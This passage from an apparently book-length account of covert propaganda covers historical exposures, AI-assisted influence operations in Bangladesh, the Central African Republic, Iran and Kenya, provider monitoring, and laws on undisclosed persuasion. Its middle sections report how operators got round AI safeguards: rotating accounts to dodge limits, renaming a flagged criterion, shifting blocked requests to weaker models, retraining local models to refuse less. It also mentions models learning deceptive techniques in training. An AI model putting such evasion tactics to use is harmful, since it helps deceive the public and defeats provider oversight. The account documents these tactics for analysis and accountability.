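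The War Office had done something similar when it investigated the corpse factory story and became more convinced of it. Ellsberg, however, read the Vietnam record as showing that successive presidents had known their measures were unlikely to win the war and had deliberately misled the public. If he was right, the division of labour kept the truth from the public and much of the government, but not from the presidents.

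### Insiders, documents and archives

When many people must keep a secret, any of them can reveal it. From the early 1950s, the CIA secretly paid for much of the work of the National Student Association, which represented American students abroad. The agency told only selected officers, after they had promised secrecy, and called them "witting". Michael Wood was not one of them, but his job was to raise money from foundations, some of which were passing on the agency's funds. The association's president eventually told him the truth, and Wood took it to *Ramparts*, a California magazine, which revealed the arrangement in February 1967.

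Other reporters soon traced CIA money to many more organisations, including Radio Free Europe. They could start from several foundations that a congressman looking into tax exemptions had publicly named in 1964. Few people had followed up on the names, which meant little until someone who knew what the foundations were for explained it.

Tobacco companies also needed people to read and sort their damaging documents before lawyers could protect them. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages while doing this work. In 1994, copies reached Congress, the *New York Times* and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson went to court to recover them and failed. Legal settlements in 1998 made millions more pages of the industry's documents public.

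Official archives open much later. David Garnett, an officer in the Political Warfare Executive (PWE), wrote its history soon after the war. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the government kept it secret for fifty years after he finished it. It appeared in 2002 as *The secret history of PWE*. Delmer had already published his memoirs in 1962.

The table gives the main public exposure in each case. People had often suspected the truth earlier.

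| Deception | Began | Exposed | Years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German corpse factory story | 1917 | 1925 | 8 | A general's reported remarks and a statement in Parliament |
| Political Warfare Executive's fake German stations | 1941 | 1962; 2002 | 21; 61 | Delmer's memoirs; the official history |
| Information Research Department | 1948 | 1978 | 30 | Newspaper reports after it had closed |
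| CIA funding of Radio Free Europe | 1950 | 1967 | 17 | Press reports after the *Ramparts* story |
| Tobacco industry's campaign of doubt | 1954 | 1994 | 40 | Williams's copies |
| US government's public account of its Vietnam policy | 1964 | 1971 | 7 | Ellsberg's copy of the secret history |
| Nayirah's concealed identity | 1990 | 1992 | Just over 1 | A journalist's investigation |
| Pentagon's television analysts | 2002 | 2008 | 6 | A newspaper's lawsuit for records |
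| Paid articles in Iraqi newspapers | 2005 | 2005 | Less than 1 | Documents and officials' statements to reporters |
| US military's fake Filipino accounts | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | Former officials and analysis of the accounts |
| LKM's invented news sites | 2025 | 2026 | About 1 | An AI provider's investigation |

The recent deceptions took less time to come out, but the comparison exaggerates the change. A deception that began in 2020 can be in the table only if somebody exposed it within six years, while one that began in 1948 could have taken almost eighty. Operations that are still secret are missing.

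### Four operations with few staff

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes four operations that needed very different numbers of people. The last column gives the report's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six.

| Operation | People involved | Work they kept | Work the model did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news in Bangladesh | One | Choosing the political line and writing the software | Headlines, stories and descriptions for images | 3 |
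| Radio in the Central African Republic | One operator and a station's staff | Setting the talking points and broadcasting | Scripts, contracts and staff assessments | 4 |
| Iranian opposition network | At least four, with managers and a committee | Reviewing and approving material | Posts, profiles of individuals and conversations | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | One | Deciding the messages | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

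The Bangladeshi operator supported the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. His software asked the model for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and in total it produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other steps turned the text into audio and video, and a second program could schedule the videos on YouTube a month ahead. He used 29 Anthropic accounts to get around the company's limits and avoid detection. The investigators found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for any of this.

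In the notes, the operator calls the output "fake news" and remarks that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator uses none of the harmless names that Bandura describes. People working alone can be this blunt because, unlike an office's staff, they don't need words they can use with colleagues.

The Central African operation employed real people. Its operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017. He had the model write job descriptions, a procedure for dismissing staff after three violations, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". He then used the model to score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep.

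The Political Warfare Executive kept information from its writers, but this operator told his staff in their contracts whom they had to support. Only the listeners were supposed to think the programmes were purely Central African. When the model flagged that the scores gave weight to politics, the operator kept the criterion but gave it a neutral name, which was meant for the software and which no employee had to believe.

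The Iranian opposition network, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, resembled the executive more closely. Its members shared an AI system whose stored instruction files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One member added the organisation's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. Correctors passed drafts to managers, and a committee approved them. The accounts did not visibly coordinate, because people who follow the same file can produce consistent material without meeting. Anthropic thinks somebody was probably directing the work centrally but could not confirm it.

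The Kenyan operator asked the model for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Under a marketing name, the same person used the same template to promote shops, with a link in every fifth post. Hill and Knowlton also worked for both governments and companies, but it assigned 75 employees to its Kuwait campaign alone. Agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to post such messages, but here the model wrote for all of the supposed citizens. The posts did not spread beyond the network.

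The operation with the widest distribution already had a radio station. The Bangladeshi case received a three because its videos appeared on several platforms, not because Anthropic found a large audience for them.

### The model as a member of staff

The model sometimes refused work. In the Central African case, the operator wanted it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and it refused. It also refused several requests from the company behind the Malaysian election platform, in one case after identifying a fabricated dossier as political defamation. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The attacks were meant for the same group of accounts that received comments about data centres and electricity prices.

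These refusals kept some texts from being written, but the operators often continued by other means. Anthropic banned the Malaysian and Central African accounts, which did more to stop the work than the refusals had.

A person who refuses is more dangerous to an organisation than a model that does. Managers have to replace him, his colleagues may ask why he left, and he takes what he knows with him. A model's refusal may delay the operator by only a minute, and the model will not resign and contact a newspaper. An operator who can switch models that quickly has little reason to worry about a refusal. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a biological research case in which software passed the requests that Claude had blocked to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

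The model can have as little context as a wartime translator at Woburn, who could object only to the page on his desk. A request to shorten fifty comments about electricity prices may look the same whether the comments are for a shop, a campaign or a government posing as the public, so whether the model refuses depends on what the conversation reveals.

Yet several of these operators told the model far more than the old managers told their staff. The Political Warfare Executive avoided giving any one translator the whole plan, but these operators put theirs in writing and sent it to an American company. The UAE-linked user kept a file, given to the model in many sessions, which stated that the model's mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and named the senior officials who were to receive the work. Such instructions help the model produce consistent material across hundreds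 of sessions.

### What the provider can see

Anthropic can sometimes find an operation while its operators are still planning campaigns and choosing targets, before a social media platform could detect anything. Operators at the Iranian state institutions hid their location with foreign telephone numbers and software that disguised their connections, but repeatedly told the model where they were and which institutions employed them. The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's report had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which set out their aims and how they hoped to avoid detection. Lawyers and journalists took about forty years to obtain comparable documents from the tobacco industry.

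The Political Warfare Executive's printers also saw forgeries before anyone else did. But they worked for the government that had ordered the forgeries, and none would have reported one to the people it was meant to deceive. An AI provider, by contrast, has customers on every side and its own rules about what they may do.

Anthropic's view of influence operations is incomplete. It found seven of the nine operations through its own investigations, but the other two began with tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner, which had independently investigated the radio station, alerted Anthropic to the Central African operator, and OpenAI supplied the lead in Kenya. Anthropic also expected the Bangladeshi operator to try to return with new accounts.

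Basu calls the leading AI companies "unlikely intelligence agencies". Like such agencies, they choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. The companies can also see the drafts of people doing nothing wrong. None of Anthropic's nine cases originated in the United States, although the American military had run fake accounts in the Philippines a few years earlier. There may have been no American case to find, but whether a provider would expose its own government remains untested.

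### Models on the operator's own computer

All of this depends on the operator sending requests to the provider's computers. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. If an operator runs such a model on his own machine, its maker cannot read his instructions, notice a pattern across his accounts or ban him. The operator can also retrain the model to refuse less.

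OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models of this kind. It could not determine why the operators in its two cases had used ChatGPT instead. Operators who still use commercial services may be the less careful ones, in which case providers' reports will give a misleading picture of the rest.

The hardest operation to expose would be one person using a downloaded model, because no colleague could reveal it and no provider would be monitoring its use. The Bangladeshi operator had no known colleagues, and Anthropic found him only because he used its service. Larger operations cannot so easily avoid involving other people. The radio station in Bangui employs journalists, who can compare their contracts with what they tell listeners, and clients who pay an agency such as LKM leave invoices and bank records. With a downloaded model, the instruction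 files are also on the operator's own disk, where an employee could copy them as Williams copied the tobacco documents.

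## Rules against undisclosed persuasion

Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has escaped the provider's rules, but he may still be breaking the law. Suppose country A's foreign ministry pays an agency to run a chatbot that poses as a retired crane driver and falsely tells country B's dockworkers that the port's insurer has stopped paying widows. A's parliament could forbid the ministry to spend public money on secret persuasion or to aim such material at A's own citizens, though the second ban would not protect the dockworkers. B's government could make the agency register as working for a foreign state, punish the false claim, or require the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

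Any one of these rules may fail to stop the deception. The ministry may have money that parliament does not control, the agency may register in a file that no dockworker reads, and the chatbot may disclose that it is a machine and then repeat the story about the widows.

### Public money

Since 1951, annual spending laws have forbidden federal agencies to use federal money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress authorises it. Congress has never defined those words, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, decides case by case what they cover. The GAO applies the ban to party political material, to an agency's praise of itself, and to covert propaganda, which hides the government's role from its audience.

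In the early 2000s, several US government departments supplied local television stations with finished news reports. Poling, a GAO lawyer, explained the method in testimony to the Senate (*Video News Releases*, 2005). A contractor filmed the report and wrote an introduction for the station's own presenter to read. Stations with small budgets could broadcast the result unchanged instead of paying to make their own story. A report on new Medicare drug benefits ended with the words "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting," although Ryan worked for a government contractor rather than a news organisation.

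GAO ruled in May 2004 that the Medicare reports were covert propaganda. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005) reached the same conclusion about anti-drug reports that nearly 300 stations had shown to more than 22 million households. The drug policy office replied that it had labelled its tapes so clearly that no reasonable broadcaster could mistake them for independent news. Bernays had defended public relations similarly in 1928, pointing out that editors knew where his material came from. GAO answered that the office had made the reports for viewers, who never saw the labels. According to Poling, even some stations that showed the Medicare report said they had misread its label or taken it for a journalist's work.

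The Department of Education argued that it did not have to name itself in its video report on free tutoring because the report contained only facts. GAO rejected this argument in *Department of Education--No Child Left Behind Act Video News Release* (2005) because "the essential fact of attribution is missing" from such a story, and viewers need to know the source to judge how far to trust the story. GAO cited Jowett and O'Donnell's textbook in support.

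The Justice Department disagreed. In *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases*, a memorandum of 11 March 2005, its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, told agencies that the ban does not apply "where there is no advocacy of a particular viewpoint". It added that GAO belongs to the legislative branch and cannot bind them. The office had advised in 1988 that secretly paying outsiders to argue the government's case would break the ban, but it objected to treating ordinary information as propaganda merely because the audience did not know who had supplied it.

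That reading gives weight to the word "propaganda", but it works only if information can be separated from advocacy. The tutoring report, for example, ended with Ryan calling the scheme "a program that gets an A Plus". In May 2005, Congress sided with GAO and required agencies to include a clear notice of their role in the text or audio of any prepackaged news story.

Enforcement remained weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, published the same month, notes that no federal body monitored agencies' publicity. GAO usually investigated only after a member of Congress asked, often because of a press report. An agency that breaks the ban must report itself to the president and Congress, however little it spent. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, notes that GAO has advised agencies that even a single dollar counts under similar restrictions. But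 GAO cannot fine anyone, and an agency can dispute its findings, as the Department of Education did after GAO also ruled against its payments to Armstrong Williams, a commentator it had hired to promote its policies. Davis (2006), in *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency’s Publicity Efforts*, reported that GAO rejected the department's defence in July 2006.

A later case is closer to the fake accounts that operators now run with AI. In 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a first-person message about the importance of clean water and asked supporters to let a service post it on their own social media accounts. *A Fish Out of Water*, a law review article, reports that the Government Accountability Office found a violation because the message did not identify the agency as its author to the supporters' followers. The agency replied that it had posted the message on its own account and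 hidden nothing. Both statements could be true, since the supporters knew the source but their followers did not.

The ban would also apply if a federal agency used a model to write comments from invented citizens, because it does not depend on who or what wrote the words. But it covers only federal money spent on audiences in the United States, so it did not apply to the American military's fake Filipino accounts. GAO also looks for a hidden government role rather than other hidden interests, which is why the Pentagon's use of television analysts was not found to violate the ban.

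### Audiences at home and abroad

After the Second World War, Congress wanted the government to answer Soviet propaganda abroad but worried that officials would use the same tools on American voters. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised an overseas information programme and, according to *Black, White and Shades of Gray* (2008), barred the government from giving the same material to the American public. Congress tightened the domestic restrictions in 1972 and 1985.

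The act mostly kept the government's open propaganda away from Americans. It did little about covert propaganda, because it governed the official information programme, not the CIA. Two years after it passed, the Crusade for Freedom began telling Americans that their donations kept Radio Free Europe on the air.

Satellite broadcasting and the internet later made it almost impossible to keep foreign and domestic audiences apart. Americans could read the Voice of America's website, but the broadcaster could not supply its programmes to American stations that wanted them. A Somali community station in Minneapolis, for example, could not rebroadcast the Voice of America's Somali service, although listeners could find propaganda from the militant group al-Shabaab online.

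The Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012, which took effect in July 2013, lets the State Department and the agency that oversees the Voice of America release in the United States material that they made for foreigners. Neither body may spend its funds to influence American public opinion, and the ban on covert propaganda still applies to both, so critics exaggerate when they say, as they often do, that the Act legalised domestic propaganda. The Act did remove a barrier that might have kept one-sided material from Americans, but that barrier had already largely failed and had never covered the Pentagon.

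AI makes it even harder to control who sees a message. A government might write an article for readers in Manila, and a chatbot might find it while answering a user in Minneapolis. The user may never see the original page or learn whom it was meant for.

### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 grew out of a congressional investigation into Nazi propaganda in the United States. Ivy Lee, whose firm had advised the German chemical company I. G. Farben, testified in that investigation. The act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company to register with the Justice Department, unless an exemption applies. They must disclose their contracts and payments and identify their client in any material they distribute for it, but the act does not prohibit any message.

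Hill and Knowlton's work for Citizens for a Free Kuwait shows how little registration can achieve. The group's filings showed who was paying, but someone watching Nayirah testify on television would have had to know the filings existed and look them up. Even then, the forms did not require anyone to state who a witness's father was. Registration mainly helped the journalists and researchers who investigated later.

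The Justice Department has also seldom prosecuted people who fail to register. Its inspector general counted seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. Prosecutors became more active after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, but in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

An influence operation that runs on AI may have nobody in the target country to register. The Chinese contractors who posed as Americans worried about electricity bills could work from abroad. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2018, when they charged the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, with conspiracy. They argued in part that it had evaded the registration system. Most of the defendants were in Russia and never came to trial.

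### Professional codes

Public relations has no compulsory licence, so its professional associations can discipline only their members. The Public Relations Society of America tells members in its code to "reveal the sponsors for causes and interests represented", a rule that would forbid front organisations. But since 2000 the society has relied mainly on education rather than enforcement.

Britain's Public Relations and Communications Association imposed its strongest penalty in September 2017 by expelling Bell Pottinger, one of the country's best-known firms. The firm had worked in South Africa for Oakbay, a company owned by the Gupta family, who were close to President Jacob Zuma and faced accusations of corruption. South Africa's main opposition party complained that the firm's campaign against "economic apartheid" had stirred up racial hostility to draw attention away from the Guptas.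 The association upheld the complaint and barred the firm from applying to rejoin for at least five years.

The association acted decisively, but only after leaked emails had exposed the work and a political party had pursued the matter. It had no power to examine the firm's accounts beforehand or to stop the people responsible from working elsewhere. Expulsion hurts a firm that depends on its reputation, but it doesn't affect a technology company that sells a thousand fake accounts or a man who writes false news at home.

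### Misleading advertisements

A regulator can also ignore who is speaking and look at what the audience is likely to believe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed deceptive advertising in this way for decades. Under its 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if a statement or omission in it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive or that any particular customer was fooled.

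The FTC's test covers statements that are true but misleading. If a dealer advertised an unreliable car by saying that it started perfectly on the coldest morning of last week, the FTC would judge the ad by the impression that the car is reliable, rather than by whether its words were accurate. Hopkins's brewer would have been less likely to break this rule, because his beer may well have been as pure as he implied, even if every rival's beer was too.

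Since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC has also required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim, the product and the harm an error could do, and health claims generally need scientific support. An advertiser without enough evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, a company that advertised its software as 98 per cent accurate at detecting AI-written text. Independent testing found that it was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose writing, and the company agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

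Stopping a false advertisement does not remove the belief it has created. From 1921, the makers of Listerine mouthwash told Americans that it helped with colds and sore throats. The FTC found that it did not, and in 1975 ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to correct the claim in its own advertising. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld most of the order but removed the words "Contrary to prior advertising" from the start of the required statement, because it thought they would humiliate the company without informing anybody. The company still had to state that "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity" until it had spent about $10 million on advertisements, roughly its average annual advertising budget for Listerine. Surveys during the campaign found that fewer people believed the claim, but many still did.

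### Why this test suits AI

To prove intent, a prosecutor has to find somebody who knew that a claim was false or meant the audience to draw the wrong conclusion. Such a person would have been easy to find in the case of Delmer's broadcasts. The most persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each, but perhaps nobody knew about any of them in advance.

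If a company used such a system to sell mattresses, the FTC could ask whether customers were likely to be misled and what evidence the company had for the claims, without settling what the model knew. A company that had never checked its replies for accuracy would have no good answer to the question about evidence. The duty to have evidence beforehand is especially useful because it makes the operator, rather than the customer, responsible for checking.

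However, the test was designed for advertisements that millions of people saw in the same form. A chatbot can give each customer a different reply, so a regulator may need the company's logs to find out what it told them. It may also be harder to judge what a reasonable consumer would make of an argument tailored to one person's fears. Both tasks would be harder if the company kept no logs.

The FTC's rules don't cover a chatbot that promotes a political candidate, because the FTC regulates commerce. American courts also protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. In 2012, the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally outside the First Amendment, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false statements in election campaigns. Federal law also prevents broadcasters from censoring candidates' own advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues'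 experiments were about political issues, so American advertising law would not cover the conversations that researchers have studied most closely.

There is a good reason for the gap. A government that could punish false political claims would have to rule on disputes about its own conduct. If Parliament had asked War Office officials in 1917 to decide whether the corpse factory existed, they would probably have confirmed the story and might have punished the people who denied it.

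### The EU's ban on harmful deception

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the use of AI itself. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including deceptive and manipulative techniques that do serious harm. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI or its output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed parts of its timetable.

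| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, including the one on harmful deception |
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August; new bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual deepfakes |

European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, set out four conditions for the ban on harmful deception:

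1. Somebody sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four must hold, and the technique must plausibly have caused the harm. As in advertising law, nobody has to intend the deception. The guidelines expressly cover a system that learns deceptive techniques because they improve its performance in training, such as Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey prosecutor. The guidelines also draw on European consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. Under the guidelines, authorities should normally consider the effect on an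 average member of the group, but may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is tailored to them.

Ordinary hallucinations may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in suitable safeguards. This exception is not meant for systems used in sensitive areas such as health and elections. An operator would also struggle to call false claims accidental if it had chosen the model's replies by how well they persuaded people.

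The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the persuasion that researchers have tested. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots that hid their purpose doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That might well count as manipulation, but at worst people received an e-book they did not want. Political persuasion is harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the recognised harms as physical, psychological and financial, and suggests that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing the required harm. A false claim that kept people away from a hospital would meet the requirement much more easily than one that changed their vote.

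The high threshold is deliberate, since the law carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. It leaves lawful persuasion outside the bans, but also a good deal of mild deception.

### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 applies much more widely and carries lower fines, of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must do what. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

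Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, sound and video. Deployers (the operators in this account) must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest. A chatbot's answer to one user does not count as published, and most advertising copy does not count as informing the public.

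The duty to label AI text does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the review must include fact-checking, not just a quick spelling check, and the publisher should make the responsible person or organisation easy to identify. Storm-1516's article, which still contained the model's checklist, would plainly not qualify for this exception.

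The French agency LKM would now have to label the articles from its invented newsrooms or have somebody check them and take responsibility for them. Either step would be an improvement but would not reveal the client. In an example from the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, so these duties fall on the agency alone. An article like those the Information Research Department supplied could also comply without a label, and without revealing the Foreign Office's involvement, if a Foreign Office clerk drafted it with a model and a newspaper editor checked it and took responsibility for it.

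The guidelines do go further in one respect. They say that providers should design AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating or sending messages, to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. An agent that approached dockworkers for country A would have to name its client. The text of Article 50 mentions only disclosing that the agent is artificial, so a company might challenge this reading in court. Another EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires paid political advertisements to name their sponsor, but an operator who has disguised an advertisement as local news is unlikely to label it as an advertisement.

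Article 50 also has gaps. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label what they post, even if it is a deepfake on social media. Open-source systems are covered, but a model on its own is not, so the duties begin when somebody builds it into a working system. Operators outside Europe are covered if they direct their material at Europeans, although collecting fines from them may be impossible. The duties are likely to work best on companies that were not trying to hide their use of AI. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new duties can improve accountability but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference and political division.

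### The FTC and the review-writing tool

The FTC also tried to restrict a tool, Rytr's AI writing service, which could produce customer reviews and testimonials. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC complained in 2024 that the service wrote genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It alleged that the feature was probably useful only for helping people deceive customers.

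Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC relied partly on the theory that a company breaks the law by giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled without admitting liability, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a general writing tool as unlawful because somebody might misuse it. He later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency concluded that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. This was the FTC's first action under a White House plan directing it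 to review old orders affecting AI.

The politics had changed, but the legal objection was reasonable. A customer who liked a kettle could use the same feature to turn three honest notes into a paragraph. But a tool that adds details the customer never supplied does more than improve the writing, and a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews has probably not bought that many products. A narrower order might have addressed both problems. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, still forbids businesses to write, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the people who use the text, and the FTC has to find them one by one.

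### What providers promise

AI companies have also written rules, some for their models' behaviour and others for their customers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not lie or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. That is a stricter standard than most advertisers accept. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the company's models not to mislead users by leaving out information that would change their understanding.

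These standards mainly protect the person talking to the model. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules to what Claude sincerely asserts, not to a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. This is sensible, since a debating student who requests a one-sided speech is not being deceived. The Kenyan operator who asked for 50 posts from imaginary citizens was not being deceived either, but the people who read the posts might have been.

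The companies deal with those readers through usage policies, which restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference. The more permissive Model Spec allowed general political arguments but forbade the model to help manipulate particular individuals or groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction was misplaced if the aim was to limit persuasive power, because personal information increased a model's persuasiveness much less than an instruction to use facts and evidence did.

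Company rules and American law also leave different gaps. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election messages but apparently had no such rule for sales pitches. Advertising law regulates sales pitches strictly but barely covers elections. A private company can refuse political work that the government could not constitutionally forbid, so a provider's policy may be the only rule that applies to an AI persuader's false claims in American elections.

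But the provider can change its policy without a vote or a court's permission. Until September 2025, Anthropic prohibited all campaign and lobbying material. It then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, because the broader ban had also stopped legitimate work such as policy research and civic education.

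## Whether it persuaded people, and what exposure did

The rules against hidden persuasion are based on the assumption that it can work, and the people who practised it nearly always said that it did. Suppose country A drops 100,000 leaflets on a port in country B, claiming that the insurer has stopped paying widows. Eight thousand dockworkers read one, 1,500 of them believe it, and 60 refuse to load the next warship, compared with 50 at a similar port where no leaflets fell.

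A's propaganda office can report to its minister that it reached 100,000 people, that it reached 8,000, or that 60 men stopped work. All three figures are accurate, but the leaflets probably led only about ten of those men to stop. Reach is how many people received a message, belief is how many accepted it, and behaviour is what they did differently as a result. Belief and behaviour can only be estimated by comparison with people who did not receive the message, and propaganda offices seldom had such a group.

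### What propagandists counted

George Creel's total audience figure of 314 million measured only reach, and did so poorly. Creel had a budget and a reputation to defend. So did Campbell Stuart, who helped run British propaganda against Germany and Austria-Hungary from Crewe House in London and described its achievements in *Secrets of Crewe House* (1920).

The German general Erich Ludendorff agreed with the British about this. In his memoirs, he compared Germany under enemy propaganda to a rabbit hypnotised by a snake. But Ludendorff had a motive to exaggerate, so his admission may not be much better evidence than the propagandists' own boasts. He had led the losing army, and clever leaflets were a more comfortable explanation than defeat in the field.

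Software has made it easier to count views and likes, but the counts are no more reliable. The company behind the Malaysian election platform built dashboards that recorded views and likes for each target, with figures in the millions for one senior official. According to Anthropic, the same dashboard let the user set how many artificial views a target would receive, and somebody asked for a million on the prime minister's account. A client who saw that figure would have been seeing views he had bought. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation of a Russian operation that imitates foreign news outlets, quotes the operatives as saying "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens", but they were unlikely to tell their superiors anything else.

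### German soldiers and Allied leaflets

One of the better early studies, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz's *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), reached a discouraging conclusion. Both men had worked on intelligence for the Psychological Warfare Division, an Allied propaganda organisation. They drew on interrogations of German prisoners, captured documents and repeated opinion surveys of prisoners, usually a few hundred at a time.

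Until early 1945, after months of defeats and vast numbers of leaflets, roughly six in ten of the German prisoners surveyed still said they trusted Hitler. Shils and Janowitz argued that most soldiers fought for the small group of men around them. While that group stayed together and had food, ammunition and an officer it respected, attacks on Nazi leaders or the justice of the war had little effect. Prisoners remembered the promise of good treatment much better than the political arguments. The best-known leaflet was a safe-conduct pass, which the Allied command issued openly. It told a soldier how to surrender and what would happen to him, and was useful mainly to men whose units had already broken up.

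The study had no comparison group and could include only soldiers whom the Allies had captured alive. It therefore missed men who fought to the death, who were presumably even harder to persuade. The historian Omer Bartov disputed the study's explanation in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He argued that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed these small groups too quickly for them to have held the army together, and that Nazi beliefs did much to keep it together. Bartov's account gives no more reason to think Allied propaganda worked, since soldiers with firm beliefs are also hard to persuade.

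Most of the surviving evidence about Delmer's stations concerns their reach. Goebbels's diary and prisoners' recollections show that Germans listened, but not how many surrendered sooner as a result.

### Radio and behaviour

Economists have since found a way to create a comparison group long after the event. Radio reception depends on hills, distance and the weather in the upper atmosphere, none of which are affected by people's politics. If two otherwise similar towns had different reception, a difference in how they later behaved may be due to what they heard.

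In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues applied this to hundreds of German districts. From 1929, the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts. By the election on 5 March, the effect had reversed, and radio was helping the Nazis. Terror and bans on opponents' newspapers also influenced that election, but they were not confined to places with good reception.

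Once the Nazis were in power, their radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews by ordinary Germans, mostly in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the same broadcasts backfired. Radio could evidently get people to act on existing hatred more easily than it could create new hatred.

In *War of the Waves* (2020), Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues studied the BBC's broadcasts to Italy during the German occupation of 1943 to 1945. Sunspots change how the upper atmosphere reflects radio signals, so BBC reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. Better reception led to markedly more resistance activity and political violence. But the researchers found that the broadcasts mainly helped people who already opposed the occupation to coordinate, and had no lasting effect on how the population felt about the regime.

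Neither case involved much concealment. Germans knew their government controlled the radio, and Italians knew they were listening to London. Both broadcasters had large audiences that chose to tune in, which most covert operations lack.

### Conversations with AI models

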